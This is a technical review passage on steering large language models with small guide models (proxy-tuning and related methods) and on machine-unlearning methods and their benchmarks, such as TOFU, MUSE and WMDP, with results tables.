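*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* uses the same formula, also at λ = 1, and calls the method proxy-tuning. Alisa Liu was lead author on both this paper and DExperts. The method differs from DExperts only in its guides. The expert is a small tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning.

The main experiment used Llama 2. The guides were the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base, and the largest target was the 70-billion-parameter base. Meta had also released a 70-billion-parameter chat model, which allowed a direct comparison. On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the large base and the large chat model. The next table gives the scores behind that average and two columns of percentages calculated from them. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's response to one from an older OpenAI model. On ToxiGen, where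 the model is prompted to continue a list of hateful statements, a lower score is better.

| Test | 70B base | 70B guided | 70B chat | 7B chat | Gap closed by guidance | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 | 53% | 32% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
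| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 121% | 107% |

Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The guided model produced no toxic continuations and almost matched the chat model on open-ended requests, but guidance closed only about half the gap in mathematics.

The last column weakens the headline figure, because the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone would have closed about 76% of the gap on average. Almost any chat model would look good beside the 70-billion-parameter base model, which scored badly partly because it received the questions without worked examples. O'Brien and Lewis got 51% on GSM8K from the older 65-billion-parameter LLaMA by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, so 9.6% greatly underestimates how well a base model of this size can do mathematics. A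 fairer measure is how much the large base model added to the small chat model, which was 5.5 points on AlpacaFarm, 9 on GSM8K, and 3 to 4 on each form of TruthfulQA.

On written answers to TruthfulQA, classifiers judged 92.3% of the guided model's answers true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter chat model, while the share judged informative was 1 point lower. The paper suggests that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which guidance leaves intact. That is plausible, but greater caution could also explain part of the result. Raising λ kept increasing the truthfulness of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, while their informativeness peaked at λ = 0.4, perhaps because strongly guided models decline to answer more often. The small chat guide also had a system prompt telling it not to share false information, which the two base models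 did not have, so the contrast included the effect of that prompt as well as the effect of fine-tuning.

Guides tuned for a single task worked better in mathematics. With a 7-billion-parameter guide trained on GSM8K's own training problems, the 70-billion-parameter base reached 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the guide alone and 67.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the guided model scored 62.7% and the directly tuned model 63.1%. Here the small guide only had to change how the large model presented answers it could already produce, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding about where facts come from.

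### The same sum, rearranged

Since the formula only adds and subtracts, its terms can go in a different order:

guided logits = small tuned logits + (large base logits − small base logits)

The term in brackets is the contrast from contrastive decoding, with a large expert and a small amateur. Here it adjusts the output of a small tuned model. The result matches a directly tuned large model only if tuning leaves the difference between the large and small models unchanged.

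That condition seems reasonable when tuning mostly changes style, because the large model should keep its extra knowledge, but it is much less reasonable when the small model has learned a lot from the tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* tested such a case with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on general code and then on Python. The table gives the percentage of programming problems for which at least one of ten attempts would work.

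| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B guided | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B guided | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Guidance improved both base models, but the guided 70-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of the small code model, scored less than 2 points above it on CodexEval and 3 points below it on DS-1000. The guided 13-billion-parameter model scored below the small code model on both. Using the small code model to guide a larger one therefore gave little or no improvement over using it alone.

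The rearranged formula suggests why. The bracketed difference reflects what a larger general model has learned about code that a smaller one hasn't. The small code model has probably learned much of that already, along with a good deal that neither general model has. Adding the difference can even do harm. As an invented example, suppose the code model gives the right function name a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, while the small base gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the large base gives them 0.5 each. The large base is only less certain, perhaps because it has learned of more possible functions, but adding the difference lowers the right name's probability from 0.7 to 0.61.

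### Which tokens change

Proxy-tuning leaves most tokens unchanged. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it changed the most probable token at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. The earliest tokens of a response were the most likely to change. But guiding only the first few tokens was not enough, because the base model then tended to fall back into endless repetition.

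On TruthfulQA, the words that gained the most probability typically appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These phrases mainly change the manner of the answer.

For the word problems, the analysis compared the two sides of each equation. The left side, such as "16 − 3", requires working out what to calculate, while the right side is just the result. Guidance raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right. The paper presents this as evidence that tuning contributes more to reasoning than to facts. But some of the difference could arise because the base model is probably already almost certain of "13" after "16 − 3 =", and a probability near 1 can't rise much further.

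### GPT-3.5 with five visible probabilities

In the DExperts test on GPT-3, OpenAI's interface showed the 100 most probable tokens at each step. In a similar test of proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, the interface showed the log-probabilities of only the top five. It also always began a new response, so a user could not choose one token and have the model continue from there, which limited the experiment to one-token answers.

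The test used multiple-choice questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The guide to follow was Llama 2 7B, trained on ten articles that the experimenters found for each question. The guide to avoid was the same model without this training. Only the letters A to D mattered, so five visible tokens were usually enough. The experimenters left out the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters appeared.

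Training on news articles raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Using its trained and untrained versions as guides raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though both versions were much less accurate than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 gained about a quarter as much as the small model. This was a best case, because the training articles came from searches for the test questions themselves. The experiment shows that guidance can transfer new facts as well as style, at least in small amounts.

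### Transferring long reasoning

Models that reason at length try different approaches, check their work and backtrack. They usually learn this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or through fine-tuning on another reasoning model's output. Both methods take a lot of compute for large models. Long reasoning is a harder test of guidance than toxicity or politeness, because the behaviour has to last for thousands of tokens.

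Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, applied the formula at λ = 1 to Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained for long reasoning. The guide to follow was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and the guide to avoid was the same model before that fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts.

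| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH (hardest level) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning guide alone | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
| 32B target alone | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| 32B guided | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| 32B tuned on R1's reasoning | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

The guided model beat both of its components on every test, although it beat the guide by only 0.4 points on the 2025 AIME. It closed 30% of the gap with the directly tuned 32-billion-parameter model and 45% of the gap with another model tuned on only 1,000 examples. Both fractions are much smaller than the 88% for chat behaviour, but this comparison is more demanding because the target could already answer the questions to some extent.

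Longer output alone doesn't explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues also inserted "Wait" whenever a related model was about to stop. The model wrote more but often got stuck in loops, and its answers didn't improve. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide improved models from other developers too, by up to 25.9 points on a set of mathematics problems.

A 7-billion-parameter guide raised the target's score on the 2024 AIME to 35.8%, compared with 22.5% with the smaller one. The comparison doesn't include the 7-billion-parameter guide working alone, so the case for larger guides is weaker than it looks. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, measured 56.7% for that model. Their settings were evidently more generous, since they also got 28.5% from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 16.2% for Zhang and colleagues, who cut responses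 off at 8,192 tokens. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model may well have done better alone.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how the guided model fails. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the model has to find which pile sizes lose. It correctly worked out that 21 is a winning position, then listed 21 among the losing ones a few lines later. This mistake broke the pattern it had been about to discover, so it went back to checking pile sizes one by one until it ran out of space. In another problem, it never found the geometric idea it needed and repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens of text before guessing. The guides gave the model a habit of continuing to check, but this is of limited use without the insight a problem needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering λ when the text starts to repeat.

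### Transferring the effects of reinforcement learning

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, started from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning a base model can already do. They took 50 solutions from a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning and fed them to the base model token by token. At 95.2% of positions, the base model's most likely next token was the one in the solution. The exceptions were mainly words that start a check, a correction or a new approach.

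If training changes so few tokens, a small model might supply the changes. Ouyang and colleagues took pairs of smaller Qwen2.5 models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and used them at λ = 1 to guide the 32-billion-parameter model, which had not had reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
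| 32B base | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 21.0 | 33.1 | 93.1 |
| With 1.5B guides | 73.7 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 25.1 | 36.7 | 93.3 |
| With 7B guides | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 | 32.0 | 41.7 | 94.4 |
| With 14B guides | 80.7 | 18.3 | 65.2 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 95.3 |
| 14B trained model alone | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 94.6 |
| 32B trained directly | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 44.9 | 95.7 |

With the 14-billion-parameter guides, the target recovered an average of 85% of the gain from direct training, and slightly more than the full gain on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems. As with proxy-tuning, the trained guide achieved much of this on its own, recovering about 65% of the gain. Combining it with the 32-billion-parameter base added 6.5 points to the guide's score on AMC but less than 1 on OlympiadBench and GSM8K. The target fell furthest short of direct training on the AIME,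 the hardest of the six benchmarks, where it scored 9 points lower.

When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the token test with a guided model, its top-ranked token matched the directly trained model's text at 96.4% of positions, compared with 95.2% without guidance. Guidance removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. The guided model still came close to the trained model's accuracy on most tests, so it probably reaches many right answers in a somewhat different way.

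These targets had no reasoning training, which is no longer typical. Zhang and colleagues tried a more realistic case. They used two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, to guide a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's output. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the 2025 AIME. Each AIME has 30 problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times, so the 2024 gain is about four more correct answers out of 240.

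Researchers have extended the approach to image generation and to methods that don't use logits. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* applies the log-ratio between two small models to larger flow models, which generate images by gradually transforming noise. In *Allspark* (2026), a small model trained with reinforcement learning takes turns with a large one writing a shared chain of reasoning. The large model only has to read and continue text, so the method doesn't need access to its logits.

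### When the small model's change is the wrong one

A guide's own test score is a poor indicator of how much it will help a larger model. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same kind of spatial questions about images. Supervised fine-tuning raised one version's accuracy to 61.0%, and reinforcement learning raised the other's to 58.4%. When used to guide a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 62.7% on its own, the supervised version lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while the reinforcement-learning version raised it to 66.3%. One possible reason is that supervised training taught the small model particular answers, whereas reinforcement learning changed how it approached the questions. Both guides made the larger model worse at judging how objects are positioned relative to each other, which it had already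 done well.

Results on larger vision-language models were less consistent than the paper's summary implies. One 7-billion-parameter guide raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, from 38.4% to 40.8%, slightly above the score of a version trained directly with reinforcement learning. The same guide lowered a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.1% to 36.2%. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge of academic subjects, each of the three guides that Xiao and colleagues tried lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 0.4 points. Training had barely improved the guides themselves on that test, so they had little improvement to transfer.

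Ouyang and colleagues measured the mismatch between small and large models. For each model size, they treated the changes in all the logits at each position in the trained 32-billion-parameter model's solutions as one list of numbers. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Guidance recovered more of the gain when the two sizes' changes agreed more closely. The whole method depends on this relationship, so the measurement is useful, but it covers only a few pairs of sizes from one model family. Larger guides are also better at mathematics, which could produce the same correlation. The measurement also requires a trained version of the large model, so users can't use it to predict whether guidance will work.

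Feng and colleagues found more specific signs of problems when they used the small pair in training. Their method lets the large model write its own solutions and rewards it for tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model. A penalty keeps the large model close to its starting point, so training ideally gives it the same product of probabilities that emulated fine-tuning computes at each step, but stored in its weights.

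The 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME was already better than the small trained model, which scored 51.3%. Ordinary distillation, which trained it to imitate the small model, lowered its score to about 50%. Training it on the small model's change instead raised its score to 63.1%, because the subtraction removed the small model's weaknesses and kept what it had learned. The same method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 72.5% to 77.6%.

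But the change was not equally useful everywhere. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about the first 2,000 tokens of each solution gave an average AIME score of 48.8%. Training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%, even though it moved the model further in the direction the small pair favoured. Feng and colleagues suspect that the later parts of long solutions caused the drop. The text there may look unlike anything either small model would write, which would again make the ratios between their tiny probabilities noisy. The best strength for the penalty also varied between combinations of models, and a higher reward from the small pair did not reliably mean better answers.

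## What it means to remove knowledge from a model, and how removal is measured

While proxy-tuning gives a large model something that a small one has learned, unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though certain data had never been in its training set. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The standard for judging unlearning is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

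Training involves chance, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as a procedure that yields each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Large models can rarely meet that standard, so in practice researchers choose a measure of distance from the retrained model and accept anything within a tolerance. They can measure distance in weights or in behaviour, and the choice matters a great deal for guide models, which leave the target's weights unchanged. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses only outputs, defining the task as finding the output probabilities closest to those of the retrained model.

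On either definition, removal does not require the model to lose every fact in the removed text. A model retrained without one newspaper's report of an election will still be able to name the winner if other papers in the retain set covered the result.

### Who wants unlearning, and why they don't retrain

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that their personal data be deleted. Copyright holders make similar demands, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety researchers want models to lose knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Historical tests like Merchant and Levy's trading example also need a model with no knowledge of later events.

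Not all of these requests fit the definition. A publisher can list its articles, but "forget how to make a bomb" doesn't specify any particular data. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. They would call this suppression and keep the word "unlearning" for a precisely specified forget set. Deletion can also require removing a skill. If a model learned to reason from an unauthorised collection of worked mathematics problems, it would still have that skill even if it refused to answer those problems. The skill should be removed too, unless the model would have learned it from the retain set anyway.

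Retraining without the forget set would settle all of this when that set is well defined, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to comply, so it can't hold a request longer than that to combine it with later ones. Outside researchers usually can't retrain at all, because they don't have the original training data.

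### Gradient ascent and its two faults

The usual alternative is to change the existing weights. Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, in the hope of running the original training backwards. Most versions add a second term to protect everything else:

quantity to minimise = −(loss on forget set) + w × (loss on retain set)

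The number w determines how much the retain set counts. Some versions replace the last term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

The first fault is that the forget loss has no upper limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 raises its loss from 0.7 to 6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion raises the loss to 20.7. The model stops producing the answer long before that, but each further cut still improves the training objective. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed with a simple classifier that the updates don't shrink once an example is forgotten, so the weights keep changing until the model produces gibberish.

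The second fault is that the retain set in practice is a small sample of what the model should keep. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, give an example that shows both problems. They used gradient ascent with a penalty on the retain set to remove a document about Isaac Newton. After five passes through the data, the model declined to give Newton's birthplace, as intended, and still gave Aristotle's, which the retain documents covered. But it no longer knew where Geoffrey Hinton was born, which they didn't cover. After ten passes, its answers to all three questions broke down into the word "Christmas" over and over. (Newton was born on Christmas Day.)

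Negative preference optimisation deals with the first fault by easing off. It minimises

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (P / P₀)^β)

where P is the model's current probability for a forget-set answer and P₀ is its probability before unlearning. This can't fall below zero, so there is a floor. Compared with gradient ascent, the pressure on each answer is 2r/(1 + r), where r is (P / P₀)^β. It starts at 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before, which for a ten-token answer means each token has become ten times less likely. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

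Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, the model collapses exponentially more slowly with this method. It still collapses eventually, and the method addresses the second fault only by adding the same retain term.

### TOFU: 200 authors who never existed

Measuring the distance from a retrained model requires training one, which takes too much compute. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by teaching a model something new and then removing part of it. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In their first attempt, most authors were born in the 1970s and many book titles contained "echoes" or "whispers", so they fixed details such as birthplace and genre in advance. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Fine-tuning on all 4,000 pairs produces the model to be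 unlearned, while fine-tuning on the retain set alone produces the retrained model with little compute.

The main score, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

The probabilities are adjusted for length. One question asks for Carmen Montenegro's genre, where the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer and an average of 0.15 to the wrong ones, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25. A model that was not trained on any text about Montenegro should usually favor the right answer less, which would make its ratio higher.

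A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. It measures the share of each model's ratios that fall below each possible value, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value above 0.05 conventionally counts as a pass, because the test finds no significant difference between the two sets of ratios.

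The test is harder to pass with a larger forget set. On the 400 questions for 20 authors, a gap of about 0.10 is enough to fail, but on the 40 questions for two authors, a model fails only if the gap reaches about 0.30. Scores on different splits therefore aren't comparable.

A model that produces random words can also score well on forget quality. It gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, which can make its truth ratios resemble the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with a second score, model utility. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single very low number can reduce it sharply. Eight scores of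 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of only 0.08.

None of the four methods in the original tests did well. With two authors to forget, none reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors, some did, but only after the model had lost much of its utility. The methods also harmed performance outside the forget set. In one run, it fell sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

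### MUSE: news articles and Harry Potter

Lee and colleagues wanted to come closer to a real removal request. Their news corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, later than the base model's training data, and its forget set has about 0.8 million tokens. Their book corpus uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set, so the model should lose the text of the books but keep general knowledge about them.

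MUSE's six criteria include two measures of memorisation. Verbatim memorisation measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set matches the original. Knowledge memorisation measures how well the model answers questions about the same texts. Both use ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference text, scaled from 0 to 100. Utility is the question-answering score on the retain set. The last two criteria measure how utility changes as the forget set grows and as unlearning requests arrive one after another.

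The remaining criterion, privacy leakage, asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Models usually find text they have trained on less surprising. The test estimates the chance, called the AUC, that a random forget-set passage surprises the model more than a random passage it has never seen, and compares it with the retrained model:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

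The retrained model's AUC on news is 0.47, close to chance. Before unlearning, the AUC is almost 0, which gives a leakage of about −100%. A large score in either direction reveals that the forget set was in the training data. A large negative score means under-unlearning, where the model still assigns the forget set unusually high probability, and a large positive score means over-unlearning, where that probability is unusually low.

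The following results are for Llama 2 7B on the news corpus.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
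| Negative preference optimisation, with training on retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

The retrained model has never seen the forget set, yet it scores 33.1 on questions about it. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) reports the same pattern with the larger Llama 2 13B, where the retrained model scored about 38 and gradient ascent scored 0 on both kinds of memorisation and on utility. Some answers can be guessed, and word overlap gives credit for near misses. For example, the correct answer to a question about what position the politician Stuart McDonald has taken up is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that guessed "The SNP's new spokesman" would be wrong but still score about 75.

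A score of zero is therefore a sign of failure. Gradient ascent scored zero by destroying the model, which can't answer questions about anything else either. Its privacy score on the 7B model looks nearly perfect, presumably because a broken model assigns about the same low probability to all text. The model in the last row has a different problem. It almost never reproduces the articles, but it still answers questions about them far better than the retrained model does.

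Utility fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and it fell further with each of four successive removal requests.

### What the benchmarks miss

Both benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set separately, but real users won't keep the two apart. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. The retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors refused both questions, while a method that first classifies each prompt answered both correctly, including the one about the author to forget. Combining the questions hardly affected plain gradient ascent, which is usually the weakest method.

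They also built a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or answer. Without any unlearning, it refused between 99.7% and 100% of the forget-set questions and left every retained answer unchanged. Their criticism is partly about how people use TOFU. The filter doesn't succeed under the original definition of forget quality, because a fixed refusal doesn't match the retrained model. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers drop the comparison with the retrained model and count wrong answers instead, and the filter scores very well on that measure. They make a related criticism of MUSE, which compares privacy leakage directly with the retrained model but treats lower memorisation scores as better.

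The utility score can also be misleading. *TULIP* (2026) cites a case in which unlearning raised a model's TOFU utility from 0.627 to 0.690, which makes little sense if utility measures retained knowledge. Unlearning probably changed the probabilities used to compute the score without improving the model's answers.

The third common benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. It has no retrained model to compare with, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it doesn't measure what the model writes. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that some tests for leftover knowledge teach the model new information, which can make unlearning look less successful than it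 was.

### OpenUnlearning and the current state

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put the three benchmarks into one toolkit and tested their measures. They trained 30 models on some form of the TOFU forget set and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The truth ratio scored 0.95 and plain word overlap 0.79. Membership tests like the one behind MUSE's privacy score mostly scored about 0.93, but were unreliable after further training or after rounding the weights to save memory. The best measure overall was extraction strength, which records how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest.

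They also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. In the next table, higher is better throughout, and the overall score is a harmonic mean.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of negative preference optimisation) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
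| Negative preference optimisation | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retain set | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO came first because it forgot roughly as much as the retrained model, and no more. The scoring is still odd, since the retrained model is supposed to be the ideal but gets only 0.58. The forgetting score counts any sign of the right answer against a model, including answers it could have guessed. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. Merchant and Levy avoid this problem on MUSE by reporting each method's distance from the retrained model, so that forgetting too much counts as an error.

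Researchers have kept using these benchmarks despite the criticism. *K-Bench* (September 2026) describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as still dominant and counts 13 methods in OpenUnlearning, up from nine. Its main objection is that these benchmarks test only the model's direct output, when a model working as an agent could reveal the same information through other channels.

TOFU and MUSE also test only the removal of what a model has just learned in fine-tuning, whereas a real request will usually concern something learned in pretraining. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) uses all three benchmarks and adds a test on a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted known examples in the pretraining data.

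## Unlearning with one specially trained guide model

Making a model forget a text is hard, but making it remember the text better only takes more training on it. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used this difference in an early unlearning method, described in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B further on the Harry Potter novels, then used the change in its predictions to estimate what a model never trained on the books would generate. Two later methods also use one specially trained guide model, but they run it alongside the target model and leave the target's weights unchanged.

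### More training as a route to forgetting

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the unwanted text, although most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a character who says "Hello. My name is Harry", where lowering the probability of "Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to complete an introduction. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" makes "Hermione" the top choice. The model needs a reasonable replacement for each token, which they call the generic prediction.

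To estimate it, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the novels, along with generated discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" model drifts towards Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't mention him, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits rose during the extra training are probably specific to the books, so the formula lowers them:

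generic logits = original logits − λ × max(0, reinforced logits − original logits)

Eldan and Russinovich set λ to 5. Without the "max", this would be the ordinary guidance formula, with the original model as both the target and the guide to follow. They ignored tokens whose logits fell, because doing so gave better results.

When the books suggest several likely answers, the formula can make one of them more likely instead of less. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 8, "Hermione" 7 and "the" 4, and the extra training raises only "Hermione", to 9. The formula then cuts "Hermione" to −3 and leaves "Ron" at 8, so the probability of "Ron" rises from 0.72 to 0.98. The formula also does little when the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1, because the extra training barely changes the prediction.

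Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second source of generic predictions. They had GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books and suggest replacements, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the rewritten text and used those predictions in the formula in place of its predictions for the real text. The top-scoring token at each position became a training label, and they fine-tuned the original model to predict these labels from the real text.

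On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on seven common benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The new model completed the sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining.

The logit contrast produced only part of this effect. Without the dictionary, familiarity fell much less at every setting Eldan and Russinovich tried, and the method failed completely on the prompt about Harry's friends. The dictionary alone could match the familiarity score, but it lowered benchmark scores more. The dictionary also relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the novels, and Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the approach would work as well on textbooks, which contain fewer distinctive names.

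The model retained some knowledge of Harry Potter. It still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and completed a prompt with "Mudblood", an insult from the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that, when asked in Russian, the model readily identified Dumbledore and described Snape as a teacher of magic. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) likewise argues that removing Harry Potter is harder than the original study suggested. A model retrained without the novels might still have learned these facts elsewhere, but the forget set also included encyclopedia-style entries that covered such facts.

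The reinforced guide was as large as the target and served only to help generate training labels. Training on those labels changed the target's weights, so the finished model runs without a guide.

### δ-Unlearning: training a guide through the combined output

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, wanted a method for models whose weights are out of reach. Their method, δ-Unlearning, starts with two identical copies of a smaller model and trains only one of them:

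guided logits = target logits + λ × (trained copy's logits − frozen copy's logits)

At first the copies agree on everything, so the contrast is zero and the target behaves as usual. For each training example, the method combines the three models' logits, applies an unlearning loss to the combined prediction, and updates the trained copy to reduce that loss. The target and the frozen copy don't change, so they only need to process the training data once. (*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both small models as trained, which is a mistake.)

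Proxy-tuning trains its small model alone, so the change may not suit the large one. Here, the trained copy learns whatever change makes the combination forget, including any correction for differences between the models. The method works with any unlearning loss but keeps that loss's faults. The gradient ascent loss, for example, still has no lower bound, so training can keep increasing the difference between the copies long after the target has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

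Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 13B as the target and Llama 2 7B for both copies. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to its layers. The task was to forget 10 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each one's learning rate until its recall on the forget set (overlap with the reference answers) was close to the retrained model's. The next table gives the results for gradient ascent, scored out of 100.

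| Model | Recall, forgotten authors | Recall, retained authors | Recall, real authors | Recall, world facts | Probability of right answer, forgotten authors | Probability of right answer, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 15.2 | 97.7 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
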